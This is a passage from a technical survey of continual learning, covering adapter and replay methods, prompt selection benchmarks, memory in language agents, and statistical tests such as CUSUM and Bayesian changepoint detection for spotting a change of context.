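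Earlier continual learning methods based on LoRA started a new adapter at each context boundary. Online-LoRA starts a new one whenever the loss reaches a plateau. It first freezes the current adapter and adds its correction to the weights $W$ so that storage does not grow.

Freezing an adapter does not fully protect the knowledge it holds. The corrections from the old and new adapters all apply to every input, so training the new adapter can still change predictions in old contexts. Wei and colleagues therefore also use an importance penalty. They calculate it only for the adapters, which keeps the computation low enough for frequent updates.

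A larger adapter can also cause more forgetting. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simple network that learns one context in full and then a second through an adapter. Raising the adapter's rank helps with the second context only until the rank matches that context's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent features needed to solve it. Forgetting of the first context keeps growing as the rank rises beyond that point.

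### When a plateau misleads

A plateau in the loss shows that the network fits its recent data, but the network may not have learned the context. For instance, a long scene with a single actor could produce a low, steady loss before the network has seen most of the cast.

If contexts change quickly, the loss may never settle, and the learner then protects nothing. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that the network converges before each shift. They argue that a gradual shift can be treated as a series of intermediate contexts. However, each of these would be short, which makes convergence less likely.

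Slow drift causes a different problem for Aljundi and colleagues' rule. If the network adapts as fast as the data change, its loss can stay low from summer to winter. Without a peak in the loss, the learner never checks for another plateau, so the penalty keeps protecting the parameters learned in summer but not those learned in winter.

Noise can also keep the loss above the threshold. If a fifth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, the best achievable average loss on new examples is about 0.5. A learner with a threshold of 0.3 would never protect this context, even after learning it well. Unlike a hand-set threshold, formal tests for a change in the data can control the rate of false alarms.

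### Replaying stored examples

Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into batches of new examples, so each gradient step also lowers the loss on old data. It doesn't require estimating which parameters matter. The main difficulty is deciding which examples to keep.

A learner with context labels can give each context an equal share of the memory. The method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, for example, keeps a separate memory for each context. Reservoir sampling, a standard algorithm for sampling from a stream of unknown length, works without labels. The first $M$ items fill a buffer with $M$ places. After that, the learner keeps the $n$th item with probability $M/n$, replacing a randomly chosen item in the buffer.

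As a result, every item seen so far has the same probability, $M/n$, of being in the buffer. This holds for the newest item by design. An older item was in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$ before the latest arrival, which replaces it with probability $\frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{M} = \frac{1}{n}$. It is therefore still there with probability

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}$$

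The learner only needs to count the items, so a boundary makes no difference to the algorithm, whether it is sharp, gradual or absent.

However, the buffer holds contexts in roughly the same proportions as the stream. Suppose it has 500 places, and the stream contains 45,000 items from one context followed by 5,000 from the next. Each item has a 1% chance of being in the buffer, so the learner keeps about 450 from the first context and 50 from the second. With context labels, it could have kept 250 of each.

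A rare context may vanish altogether:

| Items from the rare context, out of 50,000 | Expected number in the buffer | Chance that none are in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | almost zero |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60% |

A common context also loses places if it does not return. If the second context continued for a million items, the first would keep only about 22 of the 500 places.

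These proportions are right if the aim is good average performance on a future stream that resembles the past, but not if a rare context matters as much as a common one, as snow might for a self-driving car in a mild climate. Class labels solve part of the problem, since the learner can reserve places in the buffer for each class. But this does not help when contexts share the same classes, because a buffer with equal numbers of cars and pedestrians may still contain no snowy scenes.

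Replay also requires permission to keep the data. Wei and colleagues cite privacy and replay's weaker performance with a small buffer as reasons to avoid it.

### Frozen encoders with learned prompts

A pretrained network with fixed weights cannot forget how to turn images into useful features. Engineers can adapt this frozen encoder by adding a prompt, a short series of learned vectors that the network processes along with the image. They then need to train only the prompt and the final classifier.

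Many methods keep a pool of prompts, each with a key, which is another learned vector. The frozen encoder turns an image into a query vector, and the method selects the prompt whose key is most similar to the query. Ideally, different contexts will use different prompts and so won't interfere with each other. One such method, DualPrompt, uses context labels in training to assign one prompt to each context. An earlier method, L2P, needs no context labels. It picks the prompts whose keys are closest to the query and moves those keys closer still.

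In 2023, Moon and colleagues introduced a benchmark and a method for streams without boundaries. The benchmark, Si-Blurry (short for "stochastic incremental blurry"), divides a dataset's classes randomly among several contexts. In the usual version, half the classes appear in only one context each. The others mostly appear in one context, but 10% of their images are scattered across the stream. The learner sees each image once and gets class labels but no context labels. Each batch comes from a single context, so Si-Blurry is more a test of overlapping contexts than of gradual change.

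Their method, Mask and Visual Prompt tuning (MVP), also selects prompts by matching queries to keys. Training pushes the keys apart so that the prompts can take on different roles. MVP also learns a mask for each image that adjusts the class scores, and its loss function compensates for classes with few examples.

In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) checked whether such methods select prompts in a meaningful way. Using CIFAR-100, a dataset of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, they counted how often each of ten prompts was selected for each class. In L2P and MVP, the selection barely depended on the class. A newer method, MISA, separated the classes slightly better but hardly ever used some of its prompts. Even DualPrompt, which had context labels in training, selected the prompt for the right context less than half the time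 at test.

They then changed the selection rule in a version of MISA and repeated the Si-Blurry test with five random seeds:

| Prompts per layer | How the method selects one | Trainable parameters | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | By similarity to the image | 560,000 | 82.1% ± 1.7 |
| 10 | At random | 553,000 | 81.9% ± 1.8 |
| 1 | No selection | 138,000 | 82.4% ± 2.0 |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between seeds, so they do not show that one prompt is better than ten, but there is also no evidence here that selection helps.

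Park and colleagues then built SinglePrompt, which uses one prompt in each of the encoder's first five layers and changes the classifier in two ways. The first change addresses a bias in the scores. An ordinary linear classifier's score for a class depends partly on the length of that class's weight vector, and classes learned early ended up with shorter vectors. SinglePrompt uses only the angle between the weight vector and the image's features. Without this change, final accuracy fell from 87.5% to 82.4%.

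The second change, which matters far more, is to leave classes that are absent from the current batch out of the loss during training. SinglePrompt takes this technique from MISA. Ordinary training raises the score of the correct class and lowers the scores of all the others, including absent ones. If no cats appear for a thousand batches, each batch makes the classifier slightly less likely to answer "cat". Without this masking, final accuracy dropped to 51.8%, and forgetting rose from 6 to 48 percentage points.

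The table below shows the final accuracy of methods from several families on the same benchmark. Park and colleagues took all the results except SinglePrompt's from the MISA paper. Every method started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | No stored images | 500 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.4% | – | – |
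| Frozen encoder, linear classifier only | 23.1% | – | – |
| EWC | 52.8% | – | – |
| Replay | – | 60.7% | 71.8% |
| Replay with masking (ER-ACE) | – | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| MVP | 62.6% | 79.3% | 84.4% |
| SinglePrompt | 87.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |

Even when the encoder is frozen, the classifier on top of it can forget almost everything. ER-ACE, a replay method whose loss on new images leaves out classes that don't appear among them, did as well with 500 stored images as plain replay did with 2,000. The original form of EWC has to be told when the context changes, so its score may not show how well it would do without that information.

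A replay buffer of 500 images slightly reduced SinglePrompt's accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 74.5%. This may be because replay brings old classes back into the batch, which removes their masks, but provides only two or three images per class to learn from.

These results depend heavily on the encoder. SinglePrompt's final accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 88.2% however much the contexts overlapped, but it was 58.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The type of adapter also mattered. When Park and colleagues replaced the prompts with a single LoRA adapter, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.3% and forgetting nearly doubled.

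The study weakens one common kind of evidence for context inference, because a method may select a module for each input and score well without benefiting from the selection. Replacing the selection with random choice is an easy way to check. Context inference could still be useful in other settings. In Si-Blurry, a single set of features can serve all the classes, and an image's correct label never depends on the context. If the same input needed opposite answers in two contexts, a single prompt would fail without some other information about the context. Masking is also limited to cases where classes come and go. In domain-incremental learning, every class can appear in every context, so there may be little to mask.

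### Knowledge kept outside the weights

A language agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a database or a command line. Many agents learn without changing the model's weights. After each task, the program saves a record, which may be the full transcript, a summary or a general lesson. Before a later task, it searches for relevant records and puts them in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The search often turns the records and the new task into vectors and retrieves the records whose vectors are closest to the task's.

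An early example, *CLIN* (2023), updated a written memory after each attempt at a task in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation with tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at the same task, CLIN scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from its mistakes. Its memory also improved first attempts at new tasks by 13 points.

New records do not overwrite old ones, so this kind of memory works without marked context boundaries and avoids interference between gradients. But the records share limited space in the context window, and the program may retrieve the wrong ones. Old records can also become false.

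To test an agent's memory, researchers need a stream of tasks in which earlier experience is useful. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. Ordinary streams, which did not guarantee such overlap, hardly distinguished between memory designs. The controlled streams showed more clearly which designs learned from experience. On ordinary streams and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which tests agents on sequences of 100 related tasks, found that the benefit of earlier experience varied greatly between models and subject areas.

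*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in six areas, including software repair, sales forecasting and poker. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns more if the agent used fewer queries. An agent that remembers where prices are stored can save several queries on the next question about them.

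Their main measure compares the average reward with memory, $\bar r^{\,\text{sf}}$, with the reward of the same system when it starts each question afresh, $\bar r^{\,\text{sl}}$:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}$$

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved. On the database questions, the coding agent Claude Code earned 22.1 points out of 40 with memory and 8.2 without, so it gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 44%. Under this measure, a strong model doesn't score well merely because it was already good at the task.

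These are the average gains across all six areas, with 95% confidence intervals, for the systems that used either of two models:

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run of all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, which shortens its history as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
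| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short records | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| ACE, which updates a list of lessons after each question | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 had the same gain as the whole history with the same model, and did better on the database questions, with 17.2 points against 13.9. Each sequence had at most 120 items, so the whole history was still manageable, but keeping everything would be harder over months of work. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

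Memory sometimes hurt performance badly. In the poker test, an agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet. The opponent changes four times, and two opponents return later, so contexts recur. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of a bet) when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 with a notepad. Five of the twelve systems did worse with memory than without it.

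Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain into two parts. "Stability" is the gain on the first item after a change, when the system can draw only on earlier experience, and "plasticity" is the gain on the items that follow. ACE and the whole-history system with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so their gains came from learning within each context. Stability here measures how well old knowledge transfers to changed conditions. It doesn't directly test performance under the old conditions, so it isn't the opposite of forgetting. It also rests on few observations. In poker, only five of the 120 hands are the first against a new opponent.

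The database test includes an unannounced context shift. After question 20, the database gains a new column with updated electronics prices and keeps the old one. A query that uses the old column still runs without an error but returns outdated prices. To notice the change, the agent must look at the database again or work out why its answers have become wrong.

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They do not measure how often this happened, and their detailed examples show other failures. In one, an agent forecasting furniture sales revised its beliefs too readily. It decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. In another, an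 agent estimating survival rates for 36 groups of patients gave the same estimates for 28 of them, ignoring relevant evidence from earlier studies.

An agent thus has a version of the stability–plasticity dilemma even though its weights never change. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding, 2026) argues that a single accuracy score hides this problem. Its tests separate cases where an agent should update a memory, preserve it or treat it as uncertain, for example because the new information comes from an unreliable source.

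Updating the weights may still work better in some cases. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaaS* that an agent that trained on its own experience with a replay buffer forgot less, and transferred more to later tasks, than one that kept its experience in the context window. However, they tested this on only one adversarial task.

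## Statistical tests that detect a change of context

The plateau rules in the last section use hand-picked thresholds, with no guarantee about how often they will be wrong. Statisticians have worked on the same problem since the quality-control charts of the 1920s and 1930s, and their tests do come with guarantees. They also make explicit that a more sensitive test detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. After a false alarm, a continual learner may set up a new module for a context it has already learned. If the alarm is late, training has already begun to overwrite what it learned in the old context.

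### What to monitor

The most direct signal of a context change is the prediction loss, which rises when what the model has learned stops working. But calculating the loss requires the correct labels, which in many applications arrive late or never.

Tests that compare input features can detect a change without labels. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes one based on the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares a block of recent inputs with a reference block from before any change. The test subtracts the average similarity between inputs in different blocks from the average similarity between inputs in the same block. The result is close to zero if both blocks come from the same distribution.

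A test on the inputs can raise a false alarm, because inputs can shift without any change in the correct answers. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (2025) gives an example. A model learned the boundary around normal data, which always lay inside the same disc. Halfway through, the points began to cluster near one edge of the disc instead of its centre. A standard test on the inputs raised an alarm and restarted the model, which then had to relearn the same boundary. A test designed to react only to changes in the boundary raised no alarm.

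A third signal is the model's own uncertainty, for example the entropy of its predicted probabilities, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. With two classes, a 90/10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33 and a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69. Uncertainty can also be measured without labels, but it fails as a signal if the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

All three signals give a stream of numbers, so the same tests apply to each. The examples below mostly use the loss.

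### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Page introduced CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of the loss before the change and $f_1$ its distribution afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation $x$ is

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

It is positive if $x$ is more probable after the change and negative if $x$ is more probable before. CUSUM adds these values up, but never lets the total fall below zero:

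$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The test raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Without the floor at zero, $W_n$ would fall far below zero during a long period without a change, and would then take longer to reach $b$ after a real change.

Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 and its mean rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If both distributions are normal, the formula simplifies to $\ell(x) = (x - 0.35)/0.3$, so any loss above 0.35 counts as evidence of a change. (A real loss can't be negative, so the normal distribution is only an approximation.) Here is an invented run in which the change comes after the third observation:

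| Observation | Loss | $\ell(x)$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 (after the change) | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.29 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Before the change, $\ell(x)$ averages −0.5, so $W$ keeps returning to zero. After the change, $\ell(x)$ averages +0.5, so $W$ reaches the alarm threshold of 6.9 in about 14 observations.

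### How fast any test can be

The average of $\ell(x)$ after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)$, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same divergence to predict forgetting, but here an integral replaces the sum because the loss is continuous. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a rise in the mean loss from 0.2 to 0.5 gives 0.5 nats per observation, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 gives only 0.056.

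Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that this number limits every possible test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the theorem and its proof. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of observations before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. Define the delay as the expected number of observations from the change to the alarm, for the least favourable time of the change and the least favourable data before it. Among all tests whose average time to a false alarm is at least $\gamma$, the smallest possible delay is

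$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}\,(1+o(1)) \quad \text{as } \gamma\to\infty$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a relative error that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. CUSUM with a threshold of $\log\gamma$ achieves this delay. Ignoring the error term, the formula gives:

| Average time to a false alarm | Delay if the mean rises to 0.5 | Delay if it rises to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 124 |
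| 1,000,000 | 28 | 249 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay in detecting a change. The size of the change affects this delay far more, since a rise one third as large takes nine times as long to detect.

The threshold of $\log\gamma$ comes from a bound on products of likelihood ratios. If nothing has changed, the product of the ratios $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ from any starting point onward has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the probability that it ever reaches $\gamma$ is at most $1/\gamma$. CUSUM in effect starts a new product at every observation and stops when any of them reaches $\gamma$. Lorden proved that, when nothing has changed, this takes at least $\gamma$ observations on average.

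The average number of observations before a false alarm can be well above the guaranteed minimum. In the first example, a standard approximation due to Siegmund suggests that a threshold of 6.9 gives an average of about 6,400, not 1,000. Lowering the threshold to about 5.1 would bring the average down to 1,000 and the delay to 10 or 11 observations. For the smaller rise, a test tuned in the same way has a delay of about 56, less than half the 124 in the table. The formula therefore describes well how delay grows, but it predicts the delay poorly for small changes and modest values of $\gamma$. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every $\gamma$ when its threshold is tuned to give an average of exactly $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm, so 56 is close to the true limit.

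Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off on a single simulated stream, in which the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The change is invisible in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

The theorem assumes that observations are independent, that the change is abrupt and permanent, and that the test's designer knows both distributions. A learner can estimate $f_0$ from its recent losses, but it has little basis for estimating $f_1$ for a context it has never encountered, and a wrong estimate slows detection. For example, a test tuned for a rise to 0.5, with an average of 1,000 observations before a false alarm, takes about 88 observations instead of 56 to detect a rise to only 0.3.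 This test will not detect a change to an easier context, where the loss falls, so a learner that must detect both rises and falls needs a second CUSUM for falling losses.

One remedy, the generalised likelihood ratio, is to try every possible value of the new mean and keep the one that fits best. Another is to average over the possible values. In general, neither method can update a single running total as CUSUM does, so practical versions use only a recent window of data.

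An average time to a false alarm is also a weak guarantee. A test that averages 1,000 observations between false alarms will raise roughly 50 of them in an unchanging stream of 50,000 observations. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two stricter criteria. One limits the probability of any false alarm before a fixed time, and the other limits it over the whole stream.

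### Tracking the time since the last change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) computes a probability for each possible time of the last change, whereas CUSUM only gives an alarm or no alarm. The run length $r_t$ is the number of past observations that belong to the current context. The hazard rate $\lambda$ is the probability, at each step, that a new context begins. It can depend on how long the current context has lasted, but is usually constant. A constant rate of 1/250 means that contexts last 250 observations on average.

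Let $b_t(r)$ be the probability of run length $r$ before observation $x_t$ arrives. In the form that Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, use, the update has two steps. The first multiplies each probability by how well that run length predicted the new observation, then rescales them all to add up to 1:

$$b_t(r \mid x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid \text{the previous } r \text{ observations})\; b_t(r)$$

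The second step allows for a change before the next observation. Every run length grows by one with probability $1-\lambda$, or drops to zero with probability $\lambda$:

$$b_{t+1}(0) = \lambda, \qquad b_{t+1}(r+1) = (1-\lambda)\, b_t(r \mid x_t)$$

For example, suppose the hazard rate is 1% and the learner is certain that the old context was active one step ago. Two observations now arrive, each 30 times as probable under a new context as under the old one.

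| Hypothesis | Before the surprises | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99% | 76.7% | 9.5% |
| Change at the first surprise | 1% | 23.3% | 86.7% |
| Change at the second surprise | – | – | 3.8% |

One surprising observation isn't enough to overcome the low prior probability of a change, but two are. Lowering the hazard rate makes the method slower to infer a change, much as raising the threshold does in CUSUM.

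The method predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths, weighting each by the probability of its run length. It can therefore adapt without declaring a change. A learner that has to act at a specific time, for example to store a module, still needs a cut-off for deciding that a change has occurred.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average jumps when the drill enters a new layer of rock. The run length dropped to zero at points that closely matched these jumps. The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, but discarding the least probable ones, for example those with a total probability of 0.01%, keeps the average computation per observation constant.

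The first step of the update is hard to compute for neural networks. It requires the probability of $x_t$ given the previous $r$ observations, averaged over every parameter setting that those observations leave plausible. This is easy for a normal distribution with an unknown mean, because the count and sum of the observations summarise the data completely. A neural network has no such summary, and exact averaging over millions of parameters is infeasible. The method also needs a separate result for each run length, so keeping even a single best estimate of the parameters for each of 1,000 run lengths would mean storing 1,000 networks.

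### Bayesian methods for neural networks

MOCA, a method by Harrison and colleagues, avoids this problem by adapting only a small part of the network. It builds on meta-learning, in which a model trains on many contexts to learn to adapt to new ones. In one version, a neural network turns the input into features, and only a linear layer on top of them adapts to the current context, using Bayesian linear regression. This regression can summarise past observations exactly in a compact form, so MOCA can store one summary for each run length and update it with each new observation.

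Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the features by gradient descent through the change detection itself, even on a stream with no marked boundaries. The resulting features make it easy both to adapt and to recognise a change.

In a test where each context was a sine wave with random amplitude and phase, MOCA usually detected a change after a single observation. It performed almost as well as the same model given the true context boundaries, and much better than models that always used the last 5, 10 or 50 observations. When the model also learns the distribution of the inputs, it can sometimes detect a change before it sees a label. For example, one benchmark uses digits in seven colours, and the colour differs between successive contexts with probability 6/7.

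In a decision problem where only a few of the possible situations revealed whether the rewards had changed, MOCA lost its advantage over the fixed windows when changes were frequent (high hazard rates).

For a continual learner, MOCA's bigger limitation is that it has to relearn any context that returns. It assumes that each new context is an independent draw, so after a change it starts again from its general prior. Harrison and colleagues leave the reuse of old contexts to future work.

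Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, keep more of what the model has learned. Their method represents each network parameter by an approximate mean and variance. For each new batch it compares two explanations. If nothing has changed, the old means and variances carry over. If something has, the means stay but the method divides the variances by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, for example, a weight of 0.8 ± 0.1 becomes 0.8 ± 0.2, which leaves more room for new data to move it. The probability of a change is then

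$$m = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(x_t \mid \text{change})}{p(x_t \mid \text{no change})} + \xi_0\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and $\xi_0$ is the log-odds of a change before seeing the batch. This is a likelihood-ratio test, like a single step of CUSUM.

The method follows several possible histories at once, because deciding after each batch would discard weak evidence that might add up over several batches. Each history splits into a version with a change and a version without one, and the method then discards half of these versions. Li and colleagues ran it on models with hundreds of thousands of parameters, which is much larger than Adams and MacKay could handle but still small by current standards. They report better predictions than earlier Bayesian methods on data such as electricity prices, basketball players' movements and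 rotated images.

According to *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), these methods differ only in their model of the data, the variable they use to track change (such as the run length), and their rule for how that variable affects the prior over the parameters.

### Testing with an old copy of the model

*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) detects changes by testing losses, without altering how the network is trained. It scores new data with a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved some time earlier, rather than with the current network. The current network's losses drift even within one context because training keeps improving it, and after a change it starts adapting at once, which weakens the signal. The checkpoint stays fixed and has never seen the new data, so within one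 context its scores are independent draws from one distribution, provided that the batches themselves are independent.

In their continual-learning experiments the procedure was as follows:

1. The learner saves a checkpoint every 50 training steps.
2. When a checkpoint is 100 steps old, it scores all 100 batches that have arrived since.
3. For each possible change time that leaves at least 25 scores or so on either side, the test compares two explanations: one normal distribution for all the scores, or different ones before and after.
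4. If the best split fits much better than a single distribution, the learner declares a change at that point. Otherwise it deletes the checkpoint and carries on.

With $n_1$ scores before the split, $n_2$ after it and $T = n_1 + n_2$ in all, the test statistic is

$$Z = \max_{\text{splits}}\left\{T\log S - n_1\log S_1 - n_2\log S_2\right\}$$

where $S$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the variances of all the scores, those before the split and those after it. Unlike CUSUM, the test doesn't need to know either distribution in advance, and it can detect a fall as well as a rise.

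In the earlier example, with a change exactly halfway through the window, each half has a variance of 0.09, and the difference in means raises the overall variance to 0.1125. The statistic is then about $100\log(0.1125/0.09) \approx 22$. If each score is instead the average loss on a batch of ten examples, the variance within each half falls to 0.009 and the statistic rises to about 125.

To limit false alarms, Titsias and colleagues simulated the statistic 100 million times on unchanging data and read off the threshold for any chosen error probability. A long context involves many tests, so they give test number $i$ (counting from 0) a shrinking share of a total error budget $\delta$:

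$$\delta_i = (1-\eta)\,\eta^i\,\delta$$

These shares add up to less than $\delta$ however many tests there are, so the probability of any false alarm between two real changes is below $\delta$. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the average time to a false alarm. In the experiments $\delta$ was 0.0001 and $\eta$ was 0.99, so the first test after a change had an error probability of one in a million and a threshold of about 34.7. The batch statistic of 125 would easily exceed this threshold, but the single-example statistic of 22 would not. Later thresholds are higher, so changes get harder to detect the longer a context lasts.

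The guarantee requires independent, normally distributed scores. Averages over large batches are closer to normal, and for classification the researchers also took the logarithm of each loss, which helped.

The experiments used a replay learner that added a new output layer and a memory of 100 old examples each time a change was detected. Every context lasted at least 500 steps, no context returned, and the labels did not reveal the context. In two of the streams, each change replaced only one class, which makes the change harder to detect. The main comparison was with the Bayesian method of Adams and MacKay, applied to the losses of the current network. The score is the number of correctly detected changes divided by the number of all true or reported changes, and a detection counted as correct if it was within five steps of the true change. For the Bayesian method, the table uses the best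 of four cut-offs in each case.

| Stream | Checkpoint test, batches of 10 | Bayesian, batches of 10 | Checkpoint test, batches of 100 | Bayesian, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST with rearranged pixels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, five new classes at a time | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, one new class at a time | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
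| CIFAR, one new class at a time | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The checkpoint test's advantage with small batches mostly disappeared with large ones. In its worst result, 0.24, about 96% of its alarms were correct, but it missed roughly three quarters of the changes. This is expected from a test with such a small error budget.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using an old copy, because the two methods also used different statistical tests. Running the Bayesian method on checkpoint losses would have separated the two effects. The score measures how accurately a method locates a change, not how soon it reports the change. With these settings, the checkpoint test can't report a change until 25 to 75 steps after it happens, during which the network trains on the new context without protection. The learner can undo some of the damage by returning to a checkpoint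 from before the change.

### Betting against no change

Many recent tests drop the assumption of a known or normal distribution by treating detection as a series of bets. Suppose that the losses lie between 0 and 1, and that their mean in the current context is at most 0.1. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each loss $x$ by

$$1 + 2(x - 0.1)$$

If the loss records whether an answer was wrong, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and an error multiplies it by 2.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is $0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times2.8 = 1$, so the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000. If the error rate rises to 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.153 per answer on average, and the wealth reaches 1,000 after about 45 answers. The divergence between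 the two error rates is 0.154 nats, so this bet detects the change almost as fast as Lorden's formula allows.

Since the change could come at any time, a detector has to keep starting new bets. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that the guarantee for a single bet doesn't automatically cover the maximum or sum of many. Tests called e-detectors are built to handle this. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves limits on false alarms for any class of distributions, without requiring a large sample, and optimal delay for large $\gamma$ under further assumptions. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) derives a delay like Lorden's for observations within fixed limits, except that the divergence is measured from the new distribution to the closest one that counts as "no change".

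Small changes remain hard to detect even with better tests. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that a delay proportional to $\log\gamma$ is possible for any fixed rise in the mean, but the constant of proportionality grows without limit as the rise shrinks. Tests also still have to trade sensitivity against false alarms. The detector in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (2026) raises few false alarms but, for the same reason, reports fewer changes than more sensitive methods.

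Bets still depend on assumptions about the stream, and Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Premise Is the Problem* how badly these assumptions can fail. They studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series, with a small adapter that kept correcting the forecasts. Their test ranked each new error among the earlier ones and bet on the ranks. The test is valid if every ordering of the errors is equally likely when there is no change.

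On five real streams, the textbook version of the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs, while its guarantee would allow about nine if the streams never changed. Real streams may change, so this result alone is weak evidence that the guarantee fails. Han and colleagues also simulated data with no change. Each forecast covers 96 values, and two forecasts made one step apart share 95 of them, so their errors are nearly the same. In the simulations, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee but left the test with far fewer observations.

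They also found good evidence for scoring with an old copy. After a lasting change, the adapter's errors returned to normal within 96 steps, while the original frozen model's errors stayed high and could still reveal the change later. However, freezing the model did not prevent false alarms, because its errors also depended on one another. The checkpoint test could have the same problem. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so even a frozen checkpoint's scores would not be independent, and the real false-alarm rate could be far above $\delta$.

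## Why some changes of context are missed or misread

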